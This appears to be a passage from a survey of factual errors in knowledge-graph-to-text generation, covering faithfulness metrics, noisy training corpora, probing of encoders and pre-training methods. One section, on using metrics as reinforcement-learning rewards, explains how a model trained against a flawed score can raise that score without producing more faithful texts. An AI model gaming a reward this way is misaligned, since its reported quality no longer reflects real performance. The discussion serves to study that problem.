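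Guiding decoding with the FactSpotter classifier raised the average FactSpotter score on WebNLG 2020 from 91.3 to 93.2 for a version of T5 with extra attention layers for graphs, while BLEU hardly changed. But the same classifier also computed the scores. When the researchers read the 20 texts whose scores had risen most, 12 were more faithful than before, 3 were only paraphrases, and 5 were still not faithful enough. On DART, only 6 of the 20 had improved.

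### Where measurement stood in 2025

Soto Martinez and colleagues combined entailment in both directions with training on altered data, and their measure returns precision, recall and F1. They kept each WebNLG text fixed and changed its triples, which makes the correct scores easy to compute. For example, "Alice is an American writer" expresses two triples. Paired with only the triple about Alice's occupation, the text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Adding a date of birth to the two original triples leaves precision at 1 but lowers recall to 2/3. They produced 1.77 million such examples in six languages, using machine translation, and trained an entailment model to predict precision and recall.

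They also tested earlier measures on the same ratings. The table includes these results alongside others for the WebNLG 2017 ratings:

| Measure | Texts | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, with references | 2,000 | 0.51 (Pearson) | Rebuffel and colleagues |
| Data-QuestEval | 2,000 | 0.74 (Pearson) | Rebuffel and colleagues |
| Data-QuestEval | 2,230 | 0.65 (Spearman) | Soto Martinez and colleagues |
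| Entailment, no special training | 2,230 | 0.69 (Spearman) | Soto Martinez and colleagues |
| FactSpotter | 2,230 | 0.71 (Spearman) | Soto Martinez and colleagues |
| Trained entailment, F1 | 2,230 | 0.73 (Spearman) | Soto Martinez and colleagues |
| Three language models as judges | 100 | 0.64 (Pearson) | Huidrom and colleagues |

The new measure's lead over FactSpotter is small, and it was equally small on the English ratings from 2020 (0.50 against 0.48). Its main advantage is that it scores additions separately. Soto Martinez and colleagues also had four people rate 50 English texts for precision and recall, and the measure's correlations with those ratings were 0.68 and 0.63.

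The measure still makes serious mistakes. For a triple giving the metropolitan population of the Mexican town Ciudad Ayala, one system wrote "1777539 is the population metro in the country." The annotators gave this a precision of 0.12, whereas the measure gave it 0.88, possibly because its English training texts are WebNLG's reference texts, so it was not trained on the garbled sentences that verbalisers produce. But the annotators can be wrong too. They gave 0.12 to a Russian text that correctly places 11 Diagonal Street in South Africa, whereas the measure gave it 1.

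Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared 29 measures on two sets of 100 texts, one from the 2017 challenge and one with new texts about people and cities. They compared each text directly with its triples, without reference texts. Older word-matching scores did badly, with BLEU at 0.23 on the 2017 set. The averaged ratings of three prompted language models did best on that set, at 0.635, and BLEURT did best on the new set, at 0.733.

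Huidrom and colleagues describe these values as the current ceiling, but they tested none of the specialised measures described above, and Data-QuestEval had already reached 0.735 on a much larger sample from 2017. The samples are also small. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.635 runs from about 0.50 to 0.74. The language models' result was also sensitive to formatting, falling to 0.367 when the researchers replaced the special characters in the triples with spaces. The same change made almost no difference on the new texts, and the researchers suspect that the models had seen WebNLG in training.

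### From a measure to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the texts that a model generates, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. The score must distinguish better from worse texts for the same triples, and a high correlation across systems is little evidence that it can. Zhang and colleagues compared texts by different systems about the same triples and found that FactSpotter's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.84 in 2017 and 0.71 for coverage in 2020. However, these averages include only the triple sets where the correlation was statistically significant, about 172 of 223 in 2017 and 100 of 178 in 2020. For many inputs, there is therefore no good evidence that the score would favour the better text.

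The signal also has to measure both recall and precision. Recall alone doesn't penalise added facts, and a model can score well on precision by writing a single safe sentence. The signal must also be fast to compute, because training may require scores for tens of thousands of texts in every pass through the data. This favours a small classifier over a system that has to write questions and then answer them.

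False alarms do more harm in training than in evaluation because they are usually systematic. If a measure wrongly rejects one text in ten at random, the ranking of systems barely changes and training becomes somewhat noisier. But if it rejects "written in English" because its template has different wording, the model will learn to write like the template.

Texts that the measure overrates, such as the one about Ciudad Ayala, are harder to notice than those it underrates. They may be rare in ordinary output and hardly affect a correlation, but they become more common if the model is trained to produce texts with high scores. The reward score will then rise whether or not the texts improve, so testing the result requires human readers or a measure not used in training.

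## Why the errors arise: training data, objective and encoder

A verbaliser may omit or invent facts because its training texts contain the same errors. It may also have been trained on too few examples, with an objective that gives facts no special weight, or it may lose information about some entities while encoding the triples. More than one of these explanations may hold, but they call for different remedies. Researchers have cleaned training data and measured the effect on the output, whereas the evidence about the encoder is so far only correlational.

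### References that do not match their triples

WebNLG's crowdworkers wrote their texts to fit the triples, but most larger datasets are built by a program that takes sentences from Wikipedia and looks for matching triples. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the 8.7 million pairs of GraphNarrative this way in *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs*. Their program links names in a sentence to entities in Freebase, another large knowledge graph. If Freebase has only one relation between two of these entities, the program assumes the sentence expresses it. A sentence about a politician's visit to the town where they were born could therefore be paired with a birthplace triple.

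More often, the sentence contains facts that are not in the triples. *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows a pair whose only triple gives the Brazilian state of Alagoas as the birthplace of Benedito de Lira. The text gives a date of birth, calls de Lira a politician and lists two offices, but omits the birthplace. Training on this pair makes a model more likely to add a career and leave out the fact in the input.

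Two teams had annotators count such mismatches. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph to Text Generation with Large Language Models*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two annotators and samples of 200 pairs, while Shi and colleagues used three annotators and 100 pairs.

| Average per text | Counted by | Unsupported entities | Unsupported relations | Missing entities | Missing relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
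| TEKGEN | He and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EventNarrative | He and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GraphNarrative | He and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GraphNarrative | Shi and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.34 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The two counts for GraphNarrative differ almost twofold, so the figures are only rough. Both teams found many more additions than omissions.

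Kim and colleagues measured proportions instead, with five raters and 30 pairs per dataset. In GenWiki, which pairs Wikipedia text with DBpedia triples, 58% of the triples were unused in the text, and 65% of the text had no basis in the triples. The figures were 28% and 41% for TEKGEN, but only 1.8% and 0.7% for WebNLG. Individual raters put the unsupported share of TEKGEN's text between 14% and 57%, although all five found WebNLG far cleaner. The 28% of triples unused in TEKGEN is also hard to reconcile with the other study's 0.07 missing relations per text. Kim and colleagues deliberately included larger graphs, which may explain part of the difference.

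Models learn to make such additions. Agarwal and colleagues gave a model trained on TEKGEN two triples containing Neff Maiava's dates of birth and death, and it described Maiava, a wrestler from American Samoa, as "an Albanian actor". Wikipedia biographies usually open with dates, a nationality and a profession, and the model filled in the missing nationality and profession.

Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by shortening the references. Their program parses each sentence into a tree of grammatical links and finds the shortest path between the subject and object of every triple. It then keeps only the text from the leftmost to the rightmost word on these paths. For example, one sentence describes FlyBack as backup software for Linux "based on Git and modeled loosely after Apple's Time Machine". No triple mentions Apple or Time Machine, so the program cuts the sentence after "Git".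 The researchers trained one T5-large on the original references and another on the shortened ones, and three people checked the output for 100 test graphs.

| Average per text | Original references | Output after training on them | Trimmed references | Output after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entities | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Unsupported relations | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
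| Missing entities | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Missing relations | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Trimming the references removed 84% of the unsupported entities and 78% of the unsupported relations from the output. Only the references had changed, so this is good evidence that additions in the references cause additions in the output. Imitation alone cannot explain the omissions, because the model trained on the original references missed six times as many relations as those references did. Trimming made the omissions slightly worse. It also turned some outputs into ungrammatical fragments, such as "US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland."

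### The cleaned restaurant data

The best experiment on omissions uses E2E, the set of restaurant descriptions that makes up over half of DART. E2E pairs each text with a list of attributes and values, such as "food: English". *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports that the text omits or adds information in up to 40% of the pairs. One crowdworker wrote that the coffee shop Cotto was "in the city centre", although the input places it at the riverside, and left out its price range.

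Dušek and colleagues kept the texts and corrected the inputs. They wrote a script that recognises attributes and values in a text by matching word patterns, and replaced each input with what the script found. They also used the script to measure the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of attributes in the input. The rate was 17.7% in the original training data. In a manual check of 200 cleaned pairs, the script's own error rate was 4.2%.

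The researchers then trained TGen, an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, on different versions of the data. They ran it with and without a reranker, a classifier that estimates which attributes each beam search candidate expresses and picks the one with the fewest errors. The table gives slot error rates on the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | TGen without reranker | TGen with reranker |
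|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Full cleaning removed 94% of the errors without the reranker and 97% with it. Almost all the errors were omissions, and correcting the omissions in the training data brought most of the gain. A manual check of 100 texts per version, all generated with the reranker, matched the script's results. It found 22 omissions after training on the original data, 23 with only additions corrected, 1 with only omissions corrected, and none after full cleaning. With the reranker, BLEU was 66.4 before cleaning and 66.2 after, so it would not have revealed the improvement.

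Added values made up less than 0.2% of slots even after training on the original data. Additions in these references therefore hardly affected the model, unlike those in Wikipedia sentences, probably because Wikipedia's additions follow regular patterns. Sentences about films routinely give a year, a country and a genre, and the model trained on untrimmed GraphNarrative called *Goldie Gets Along* "a 1951 American comedy film", with the wrong year. Crowdworkers' additions are probably more varied, so a model is less likely to learn any one of them.

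Cleaning also raised the number of distinct inputs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, because texts that had shared one input were now paired with different ones. This greater variety might have reduced errors by itself. Dušek and colleagues credit the improvement to the more accurate data, but they planned further experiments to separate the two effects. Cleaning did little for SC-LSTM, a recurrent network with a gate that controls which attributes it expresses. Its error rate fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%.

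Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of noise, training T5-large on 50,000 pairs with high Data-QuestEval scores or on 50,000 with low ones. BLEU was 45.0 with the high-scoring pairs and 43.2 with the low-scoring ones. This difference is little evidence about factual errors, because some of the low-scoring texts were broken sentences, such as "The Piano Sonata No.", and they did not count the facts in the output.

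Noise in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on WebNLG also omit facts, and its references leave out far too few to account for these omissions. In a manual check of 110 texts by a T5-large trained on WebNLG, Priyanka and colleagues found 11 with an omission. On the whole 2017 test set, an automatic judge flagged a missing triple in 3% of this model's texts about one or two triples and in 27% of those about four or more.

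### An objective that gives facts no special weight

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of each reference token. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between "minutes" and "hours" after "Alan Shepard spent 130170", and between "home" and "land" in "the home of the purple finch". The loss is 0.69 at both tokens, although "hours" would multiply Shepard's time in space by sixty and "land" would change only the style.

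The equal weighting becomes a problem when examples are scarce or wrong, because nothing in the loss then favours learning facts over phrases. With unlimited and accurate references, it would not matter. No reference would contain "hours", so the loss would be lowest for a model that never generates it.

Noise and decoding can also combine to make omissions more common in the output than in the references. Suppose that 40% of the references for some input end after "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire", while the other 60% continue the sentence in three equally common ways. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the full stop a probability of 0.4 and each continuation 0.2. Greedy decoding always chooses the full stop, so the omission found in 40% of the references appears in every output for that input.

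The E2E experiment provides some evidence that a more probable text can be less faithful in practice. Dušek and colleagues used the same trained generator with and without the reranker, so the reranker changed only the choice among the candidates. After training on the original data, it cut the error rate from 15.94% to 4.27%. A reranker that used the script itself, and so made almost no mistakes, reached 1.80%. Beam search had therefore usually found a nearly complete text, but the model had given a less complete one a higher probability. After cleaning, reranking could lower the error rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the model had ranked incomplete texts higher mainly because of the references.

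*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists exposure bias, another weakness of this kind of training, among the causes of hallucination. During training, the model always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to recover from. This might explain how Nurhan Atasoy became "Guran Ataturk" in one of BART's texts. After the unfamiliar opening "Guran", the model may have fallen back on a famous Turkish surname. It is unclear how many errors on WebNLG arise this way.

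The shortage of training examples may matter more than the form of the loss. Shi and colleagues count 2,730 entities and 354 relations in WebNLG, while Wikidata has about 52 million entities and 6,236 relations. A verbaliser must therefore write many names that were not in its training data, and scores fall sharply on unseen categories. Faille and colleagues found a similar gap in texts generated by BART. Their annotators confirmed an omission or distortion in 1,892 of 35,373 texts about training graphs (5%) and in 3,194 of 6,367 texts about test graphs (50%). The true rates are higher, because the annotators saw only texts that a program had flagged. Still, the objective produced fairly reliable texts for the training graphs.

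Kedzie and McKeown (2019), in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, sampled new pairs of input and text from a trained model and added them to the training data, without changing the architecture. Even simple encoder-decoders with greedy decoding then matched the best systems of the time in human ratings. Ordinary likelihood training can thus produce accurate text if there are enough suitable examples. Experiments with reinforcement-learning rewards test the objective more directly, because they keep the model and data fixed and change only the loss.

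### Triple order and decoding method

Faille and colleagues suspected that the encoder produces a weaker signal for an entity that the text later omits. To test this, they took 16,657 graphs from WebNLG and 6,000 from KELM and shuffled the triples of each graph into several orders. They gave the resulting 93,488 inputs to their fine-tuned BART-large, which led to 71,644 distinct pairs of graph and text.

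Their entity detector flagged 33,160 of the texts as missing something. The student annotators checked 12,886 of these, which took 587 hours, and found omissions in 6,249 and distortions in 6,518. A third of the checked texts had neither. Agreement between pairs of students ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Because the detector tolerates small differences in spelling, the students would usually not have seen a text whose only error was one slightly misspelt name.

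BART often generated a different text when given the same triples in a different order. The order may also affect accuracy, since an entity's position in the input was among the best predictors of whether BART would distort its name. About 13% of the entities in the hand-checked data appeared in some texts and were missing from others, but Faille and colleagues do not report how often the order alone caused this.

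Prompted models may be less sensitive to linearisation. He and colleagues tried different linearisations with Mistral-7B and found little effect, perhaps because newer models represent word positions differently. However, their scores measured similarity to reference texts, and such scores can stay the same even when the model omits different facts.

Faille and colleagues also compared four decoding methods: greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling (from the 50 most probable tokens) and top-p sampling (from the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.9). On the 1,779 WebNLG test graphs, the detector reported a missing entity in 844 texts with greedy decoding and in 974 to 985 with each of the other three methods.

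For 500 of these graphs, annotators checked all four texts by hand. For each pair of decoding methods, the researchers then divided the number of entities omitted under both methods by the number omitted under at least one, and did the same for distortions. The average overlap ranged from 0.53 to 0.63 for omissions and from 0.69 to 0.81 for distortions. The researchers conclude that the decoding method is probably not the main cause of the errors and turn to the encoder.

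The comparison cannot distinguish a faulty encoder from a faulty decoder, because all four methods use the same decoder network. If that network's attention skips an entity, the entity can go missing whichever method chooses the tokens. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 also share only three quarters of their members, so roughly a quarter of the omitted entities would differ. The encoder's output for a given input is the same under every method, so it cannot by itself explain those differences.

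### Two probes of the encoder

A probe tests whether a network's internal vectors contain information about some property. The simpler of the two probes by Faille and colleagues has no trainable parts. It replaces an entity in the input with an "unknown" token and measures how much the encoding changes. For the graph about Nurhan Atasoy, BART's text mentions Istanbul but omits Turkey. If the encoder represents Turkey only weakly, removing Turkey should change the encoding less than removing Istanbul.

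Let g be the encoding of the full graph, o an omitted entity and m₁ to m_K the mentioned ones. A backslash marks the encoding of the graph without an entity. The probe checks whether

$$\mathrm{sim}(g, g^{\setminus o}) > \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(g, g^{\setminus m_k}), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(g, g') = \cos(\bar g, \bar g')$$

Here ḡ is the average of the encoder's vectors, and the cosine is 1 if two averages point in the same direction. The result is the share of cases in which the inequality holds, so chance level is 0.5. For distortions, o is a distorted entity instead.

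| Source of the graphs | Omissions | Distortions |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG training set | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| WebNLG development set | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| WebNLG test set, seen categories | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| WebNLG test set, unseen categories | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| KELM | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The overall figure for omissions supports the hypothesis, but the probe is close to chance on unseen WebNLG categories. Faille and colleagues suggest that the encoder represents unfamiliar graphs less distinctively, but KELM's graphs are also unfamiliar and gave the highest figure. The overall result for distortions is below chance, which a weak signal cannot explain. Removing a distorted entity usually changed the encoding more than removing a mentioned one.

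The probe may also detect how many triples an entity appears in, rather than signal strength alone. Removing an entity that appears in several triples, such as the subject of a biography, changes more of the input. If BART rarely omits such entities, the ones it does omit would tend to pass the test even if the encoder represented every entity equally well.

The second probe is a two-layer neural network that takes the average encoding of a graph and the encoding of one entity, and predicts whether the text will express that entity correctly. Its F1 score for finding errors was 0.69 for omissions and 0.79 for distortions. As an upper bound, the researchers trained a similar network to tell entities in the graph from entities not in it, and it reached 0.97.

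The researchers ran two controls to check that the classifier was not just memorising names. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty entities) fell to 0.50, which is chance, when they shuffled the labels in its training data, and to 0.49 when they gave the encoder random weights. The classifier also did well on entities that BART mentioned in some texts and omitted in others, with an F1 of 0.81. On omissions in unseen categories, its balanced accuracy was 0.77, the same as overall, so it does not share the cosine probe's weakness there.

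A classifier trained on omissions was no better than chance at detecting distortions, and vice versa. The two errors therefore seem to correspond to different patterns in the encoding, which is also evidence against treating a distortion as a mild omission.

Faille and colleagues then tried to predict errors without the encoder, using logistic regression on 12 features of the entity, the graph and the training data. The table compares F1 scores on held-out data.

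| Predictor | Omissions | Distortions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with access to the encoding | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Regression on 12 features | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The regression performs almost as well as the classifier when both errors are taken together, so the encoding may add little to what is visible in the input. The encoding is much more informative for omissions alone. The features most closely linked to distortions were the entity's position, how often it occurs in the graph, whether it is a subject or an object, and the number of triples. The entity's frequency in the training data was one of the 12 features but not among the most relevant, which is some evidence that rarity is not the main cause of garbled names. However, the regression results were unstable, and the researchers averaged them over three runs.

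The study repeated both probes on the small version of T5. The cosine probe reached 0.89 overall and 0.81 on unseen categories, much better than with BART, and the classifier had an F1 of 0.80. But the T5 labels came from the detector alone, with no manual check, and only 52% of the entities it flagged as omitted in BART's texts were real omissions. Such mistakes can inflate the results. On BART's training graphs, the cosine probe scored 0.83 with the detector's labels and only 0.64 with the students' labels for omissions, although on KELM the detector's labels gave the lower score.

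Both models were also fairly weak. On the WebNLG 2020 test set, the BART model scored 31 BLEU and the T5 model 34, whereas the T5-large of Priyanka and colleagues reached 54. Even if the encoders of these weaker models lose information, a stronger model's encoder may not.

### From prediction to cause

Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder plays an important role in omissions and distortions, but their probes show only that the errors can be predicted from the encoding. With greedy decoding, the decoder always writes the same text for the same encoding, so the encoding determines every error, whichever part of the network is at fault. Even if the encoder stored an entity such as Turkey perfectly and the decoder always ignored the last entity in a long graph, a probe could predict the omission from the entity's position and the length of the graph. Faille and colleagues acknowledge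 that probing relies on correlations, and they recommend intervening on the encodings.

The usual intervention is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as running a model on two similar inputs and copying an internal vector from the first run into the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the vector was enough to cause the difference, and if it stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere.

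BART's sensitivity to triple order would supply suitable pairs. An experimenter could take a graph that leads to a text with Turkey in one order and without it in another, and copy only the vectors for Turkey from the good run into the bad one. Copying all the vectors would prove nothing, because the decoder would then simply repeat the good text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard measure of the effect, which in this case would be

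$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{bad}}}{P_{\text{good}} - P_{\text{bad}}}$$

where P is the probability that the text mentions Turkey. If it is 0.8 in the good run, 0.1 in the bad run and 0.66 after patching, the recovery is 0.8, and most of the problem lies in the vectors for Turkey. A recovery near 0 would point to the decoder or to the other vectors. Copying the vectors of an entity that both texts mention would serve as a control.

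High recovery would still not prove that the encoder had lost the information, since the decoder might respond badly to an unusual but complete vector. A second intervention could settle this by leaving the encoding unchanged and increasing the decoder's attention to Turkey. If the decoder then generates "Turkey", the encoding already contained the information.

No one appears to have published such an experiment on an RDF verbaliser. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a design that could isolate the decoder's role. The design copies internal states in both directions between a correct and a hallucinated run of the same prompt. In a model like BART, two runs on the same input have identical encodings, so any difference between their texts must arise during decoding.

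The closest experiment on omissions is in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which studies summaries by large language models. It used 57 pairs of summaries, one that includes a certain fact and one that omits it. The researchers altered the fact in the source text, then restored Falcon-7B's original internal states at that position, one layer at a time. At each layer, they measured how differently this affected the model's scores for the two summaries, and compared the result with the same procedure on an unaltered part of the source. The effect was stronger in the earlier layers, so how the model represents the source influences whether it favours the complete summary. But the researchers warn that this does not show where the model stores the fact. Falcon-7B also has no separate encoder, so the experiment cannot show that an encoder causes omissions.

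## Denoising pre-training and added training pairs

WebNLG has accurate references but covers only a few thousand entities, while the larger corpora built from Wikipedia contain many unsupported statements. One workaround is to train a model on ordinary sentences before training it on WebNLG. These sentences come without triples, so developers have to create an input for each one. They can corrupt the sentence and train the model to restore it, or extract triples from the sentence and train the model to turn them back into text. Montella and colleagues at the French company Orange tried both methods, separately and together, for the 2020 WebNLG challenge.

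### Restoring a sentence from its content words

Montella and colleagues started with 103 million sentences from Wikipedia. They dropped fragments, very long sentences and sentences with special characters, which left 57 million. A program then labelled each word with its part of speech and kept nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the published examples, numbers are also kept. The sentence "In 1860 few of the streets north of 42nd had been graded." becomes "1860 few streets north 42nd graded." The model learns to write the full sentence from these words.

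The damaged sentence resembles a linearised triple. "Alan Shepard born New Hampshire" is close to "Alan Shepard birthPlace New Hampshire", and the model has to add the connecting words to both. Restoring the sentence also encourages faithful writing, because the input already contains the sentence's names and numbers and the model does best if it uses all of them and adds none.

BART's pre-training hides whole stretches of text. If "New Hampshire" is hidden, the model has to predict where Shepard was born. This teaches it facts about the world, but also trains it to write plausible facts that the input does not contain. Montella and colleagues instead chose noise so that the input would keep its factual content, as triples do.

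However, their noise removes some information about relations. The program drops auxiliary verbs and prepositions, so "Smith succeeded Jones" and "Smith was succeeded by Jones" both become "Smith succeeded Jones". The model can then only guess who came first. This pre-training may therefore do little to prevent reversed relations, and might even encourage them.

### Extracted triples and how they teach additions

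For the second corpus, the researchers ran Stanford OpenIE on the same sentences. This extractor has no fixed list of relations and instead uses words from the sentence. From "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii." it returns (Barack Obama, was born in, Hawaii), but also the useless triple (Barack Obama, was, born). To remove such near-duplicates, the researchers joined the words of each triple into a string and compared all the strings from a sentence in pairs:

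1. If one string contains the other, they keep the longer one.
2. If two strings differ by at most two edits, they also keep the longer one.
3. If two strings have a BLEU score above 50 against each other, they keep the one with the higher BLEU score against the sentence.

Montella and colleagues preferred long triples because a model trained on inputs with gaps learns to add facts, as with the mismatched Wikipedia corpora. However, the filter can create such gaps. For example, the extractor might return one triple for each year in the sentence "Alan Shepard flew in space in 1961 and 1971". The two triples differ by a single digit, so the filter would discard one of them, and the model would have to write a year that is missing from its input. The BLEU rule would have the same effect, since the triples score 81 against each other. Montella and colleagues do not report how much of each sentence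 the remaining triples cover. They knew that many triples were wrong or missing, so they used the corpus only for pre-training, so that the model would be trained last on WebNLG's cleaner pairs.

### Results of the ablation

The researchers compared four versions of a standard transformer. Castro Ferreira and colleagues' overview of the challenge calls it BART, but the team's own paper describes a plain transformer with no earlier training. The researchers trained one version only on WebNLG. They first trained the second to restore damaged sentences, the third to verbalise the extracted triples, and the fourth to do both, in that order. The table gives BLEU on the 2020 test set.

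| Pre-training | Seen categories | Unseen entities | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.24 | 12.90 | 11.17 |
| Damaged sentences | 57.30 | 29.16 | 21.02 |
| Extracted triples | 59.32 | 35.77 | 23.26 |
| Both | 57.49 | 32.33 | 23.42 |

Pre-training helped a little on seen categories and much more elsewhere. The gain was largest for unseen entities in familiar categories, probably because Wikipedia contains many new names but no examples of DBpedia's relation names. A model can't learn from either corpus how to handle an unfamiliar label such as "birthPlace".

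Some of the gain may come from the vocabulary, which Montella and colleagues built from all of WebNLG, including the test set. If a piece of a word occurs only in test names, a model trained on WebNLG alone never learns to use it, whereas a model pre-trained on Wikipedia probably does. This could make the version without pre-training look worse than it would with an ordinary vocabulary. All four versions also had word pieces suited to the test names, which they would not have for new names. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this vocabulary to improve results on this test set, not to help the model generalise.

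The extracted triples worked better than the damaged sentences, even though the triple corpus was only about a fifth of the size. Its inputs mark subject, relation and object the same way WebNLG's do, so the model does not have to learn a new format during fine-tuning. The relations also keep small words such as "was" and "by", so "was succeeded by" remains distinct from "succeeded".

It is less clear why using both corpora was worse than using the triples alone. On unseen categories, the combined model scores very slightly higher in BLEU but lower on the other three measures, including BLEURT. Montella and colleagues suspect that the two input formats interfere with each other. But the combined model was trained on the triples after the damaged sentences, and ten passes through the triple corpus should have given it time to adapt.

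The difference may also be partly chance. The researchers repeated all four runs with curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones. In each of the first 30 passes through WebNLG, training began with single triples and ended with the largest sets. Eight of the twelve BLEU scores fell and four rose, mostly by about a point or less. The largest change was a drop of 3.78 points on unseen entities for the model pre-trained on triples alone. With this ordering, the combined model scored slightly higher than that model on seen categories (58.81 against 58.36) and on unseen entities (32.69 against 31.99). The apparent harm from combining the corpora thus disappeared when only the order of the WebNLG examples changed. The paper gives one score per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between identical runs.

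### General pre-training at WebNLG 2020

Other teams used models pre-trained on far more text. Kasner and Dušek (*Train Hard, Finetune Easy*, 2020) fine-tuned mBART, a version of BART for 25 languages. They argue that, for such a model, linearised triples resemble damaged text, with the names intact, the relations shortened, the function words missing and the order shuffled. Li, Maskharashvili and colleagues (*Leveraging Large Pretrained Models for WebNLG 2020*, 2020) used T5-large for English and mBART for Russian. Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo (*NILC at WebNLG+*) fine-tuned the large version of BART.

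The table compares their BLEU scores with those of Montella and colleagues. It also includes the official baseline, FORGe, which generates text using about 2,000 hand-written rules, and a BART system from Facebook.

| System | Seen categories | Unseen entities | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 55.2 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Transformer pre-trained on extracted triples | 59.3 | 35.8 | 23.3 |
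| BART (Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo) | 56.2 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| BART (Facebook) | 61.3 | 50.3 | 46.2 |
| mBART (Kasner and Dušek) | 59.1 | 51.2 | 42.2 |
| T5-large (Li and colleagues) | 61.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| FORGe, rules only | 43.0 | 40.2 | 37.6 |

On unseen categories, T5-large scored twice as high as the transformer pre-trained on extracted triples. Pre-training greatly improved that transformer's score, but it remained well below that of FORGe, a rule-based program.

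General pre-training does not guarantee good results, as the two BART systems show. Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo lowercased the triples and joined them without markers, and they suspect that BART could not tell where one triple ended and the next began. Facebook's team compared several ways of linearising the graph, including one with brackets. They also pre-trained BART further on about 17,000 entries from DocRED, a corpus of sentences with automatically extracted relations. The 30-point gap between the two systems on unseen categories could be due to the input format, the additional pairs or other training choices.

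Additional denoising did not clearly help T5. Before fine-tuning the model, a team from the National University of Ireland trained it to fill in masked words in WebNLG's texts and in DBpedia's summaries of entities from the training set. It scored 58.3, 52.8 and 45.6, close to the results of Li and colleagues, who skipped this step.

The choice of additional sentences may matter more than their number. A team from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia parsed text from Wikipedia pages about entities similar to WebNLG's to create more training pairs, for a total of about 350,000. The team's transformer scored 29.5 on unseen categories, six points more than the model pre-trained on millions of extracted triples, but it scored eight points less on seen categories.

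### Restoring damaged triples

Pre-training can also teach a model to restore damaged data. In *Unified Denoising Pretraining and Finetuning for Data and Texts*, a study from Amazon, Xian, Li and colleagues masked entities, relation names and markers in linearised triples and trained one model to restore both these and damaged sentences. They used about 700,000 small graphs and a similar number of sentences, and started either from random weights or from mBART50, a translation model for 50 languages. For comparison, they also pre-trained one model on automatically matched pairs of data and text.

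| Starting point | BLEU on WebNLG | BLEU on E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 57.16 | 64.25 |
| Random weights, then matched pairs | 62.58 | 66.34 |
| Random weights, then denoising | 63.24 | 67.56 |
| mBART50 | 65.25 | 68.85 |
| mBART50, then denoising | 65.43 | 68.17 |

Denoising pre-training raised the WebNLG score by six points when the model started from random weights. When the model started from mBART50, it raised the WebNLG score by only 0.18 points and lowered the score on the E2E restaurant data by 0.68. The record E2E score therefore came from mBART50 without the new pre-training, although the paper's abstract credits that pre-training with record scores on both datasets.

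In this study, denoising did slightly better than added pairs, whereas the Orange team found the opposite. Xian and colleagues' damaged triples have the same markers as the fine-tuning inputs, so both results are consistent with the idea that a familiar input format helps. But restoring triples could also lead the model to add facts to its text. If the object of (Alan Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire) is masked, the model has to supply it from memory, and it may do the same when it verbalises triples. Xian and colleagues report only BLEU, so their results can't show whether this happens.

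### Triples written by a language model

Language models have since made much better pairs possible. Kim and colleagues took the first sentence of every suitable article in the English Wikipedia and had Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) write the matching triples, with three WebNLG examples in the prompt. They skipped sentences that began with a pronoun, because it would be unclear what the pronoun refers to, and removed remarks in brackets. They then scored each pair with Data-QuestEval, the question-based measure, and dropped those below 0.3, which was less than 2% of the 6.06 million pairs. The resulting dataset, WikiOFGraph, has 5.85 million training pairs with about 8.2 million entities and 140,733 relation names.

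In KELM, a model wrote texts for existing triples. For these pairs, people wrote the texts and a model produced the triples, so a verbaliser learns from natural sentences and any mistakes the model made are in the verbaliser's input. Five raters judged 30 pairs and GPT-4o judged 1,000. The raters and GPT-4o both found about as few unused triples and unsupported passages as in WebNLG.

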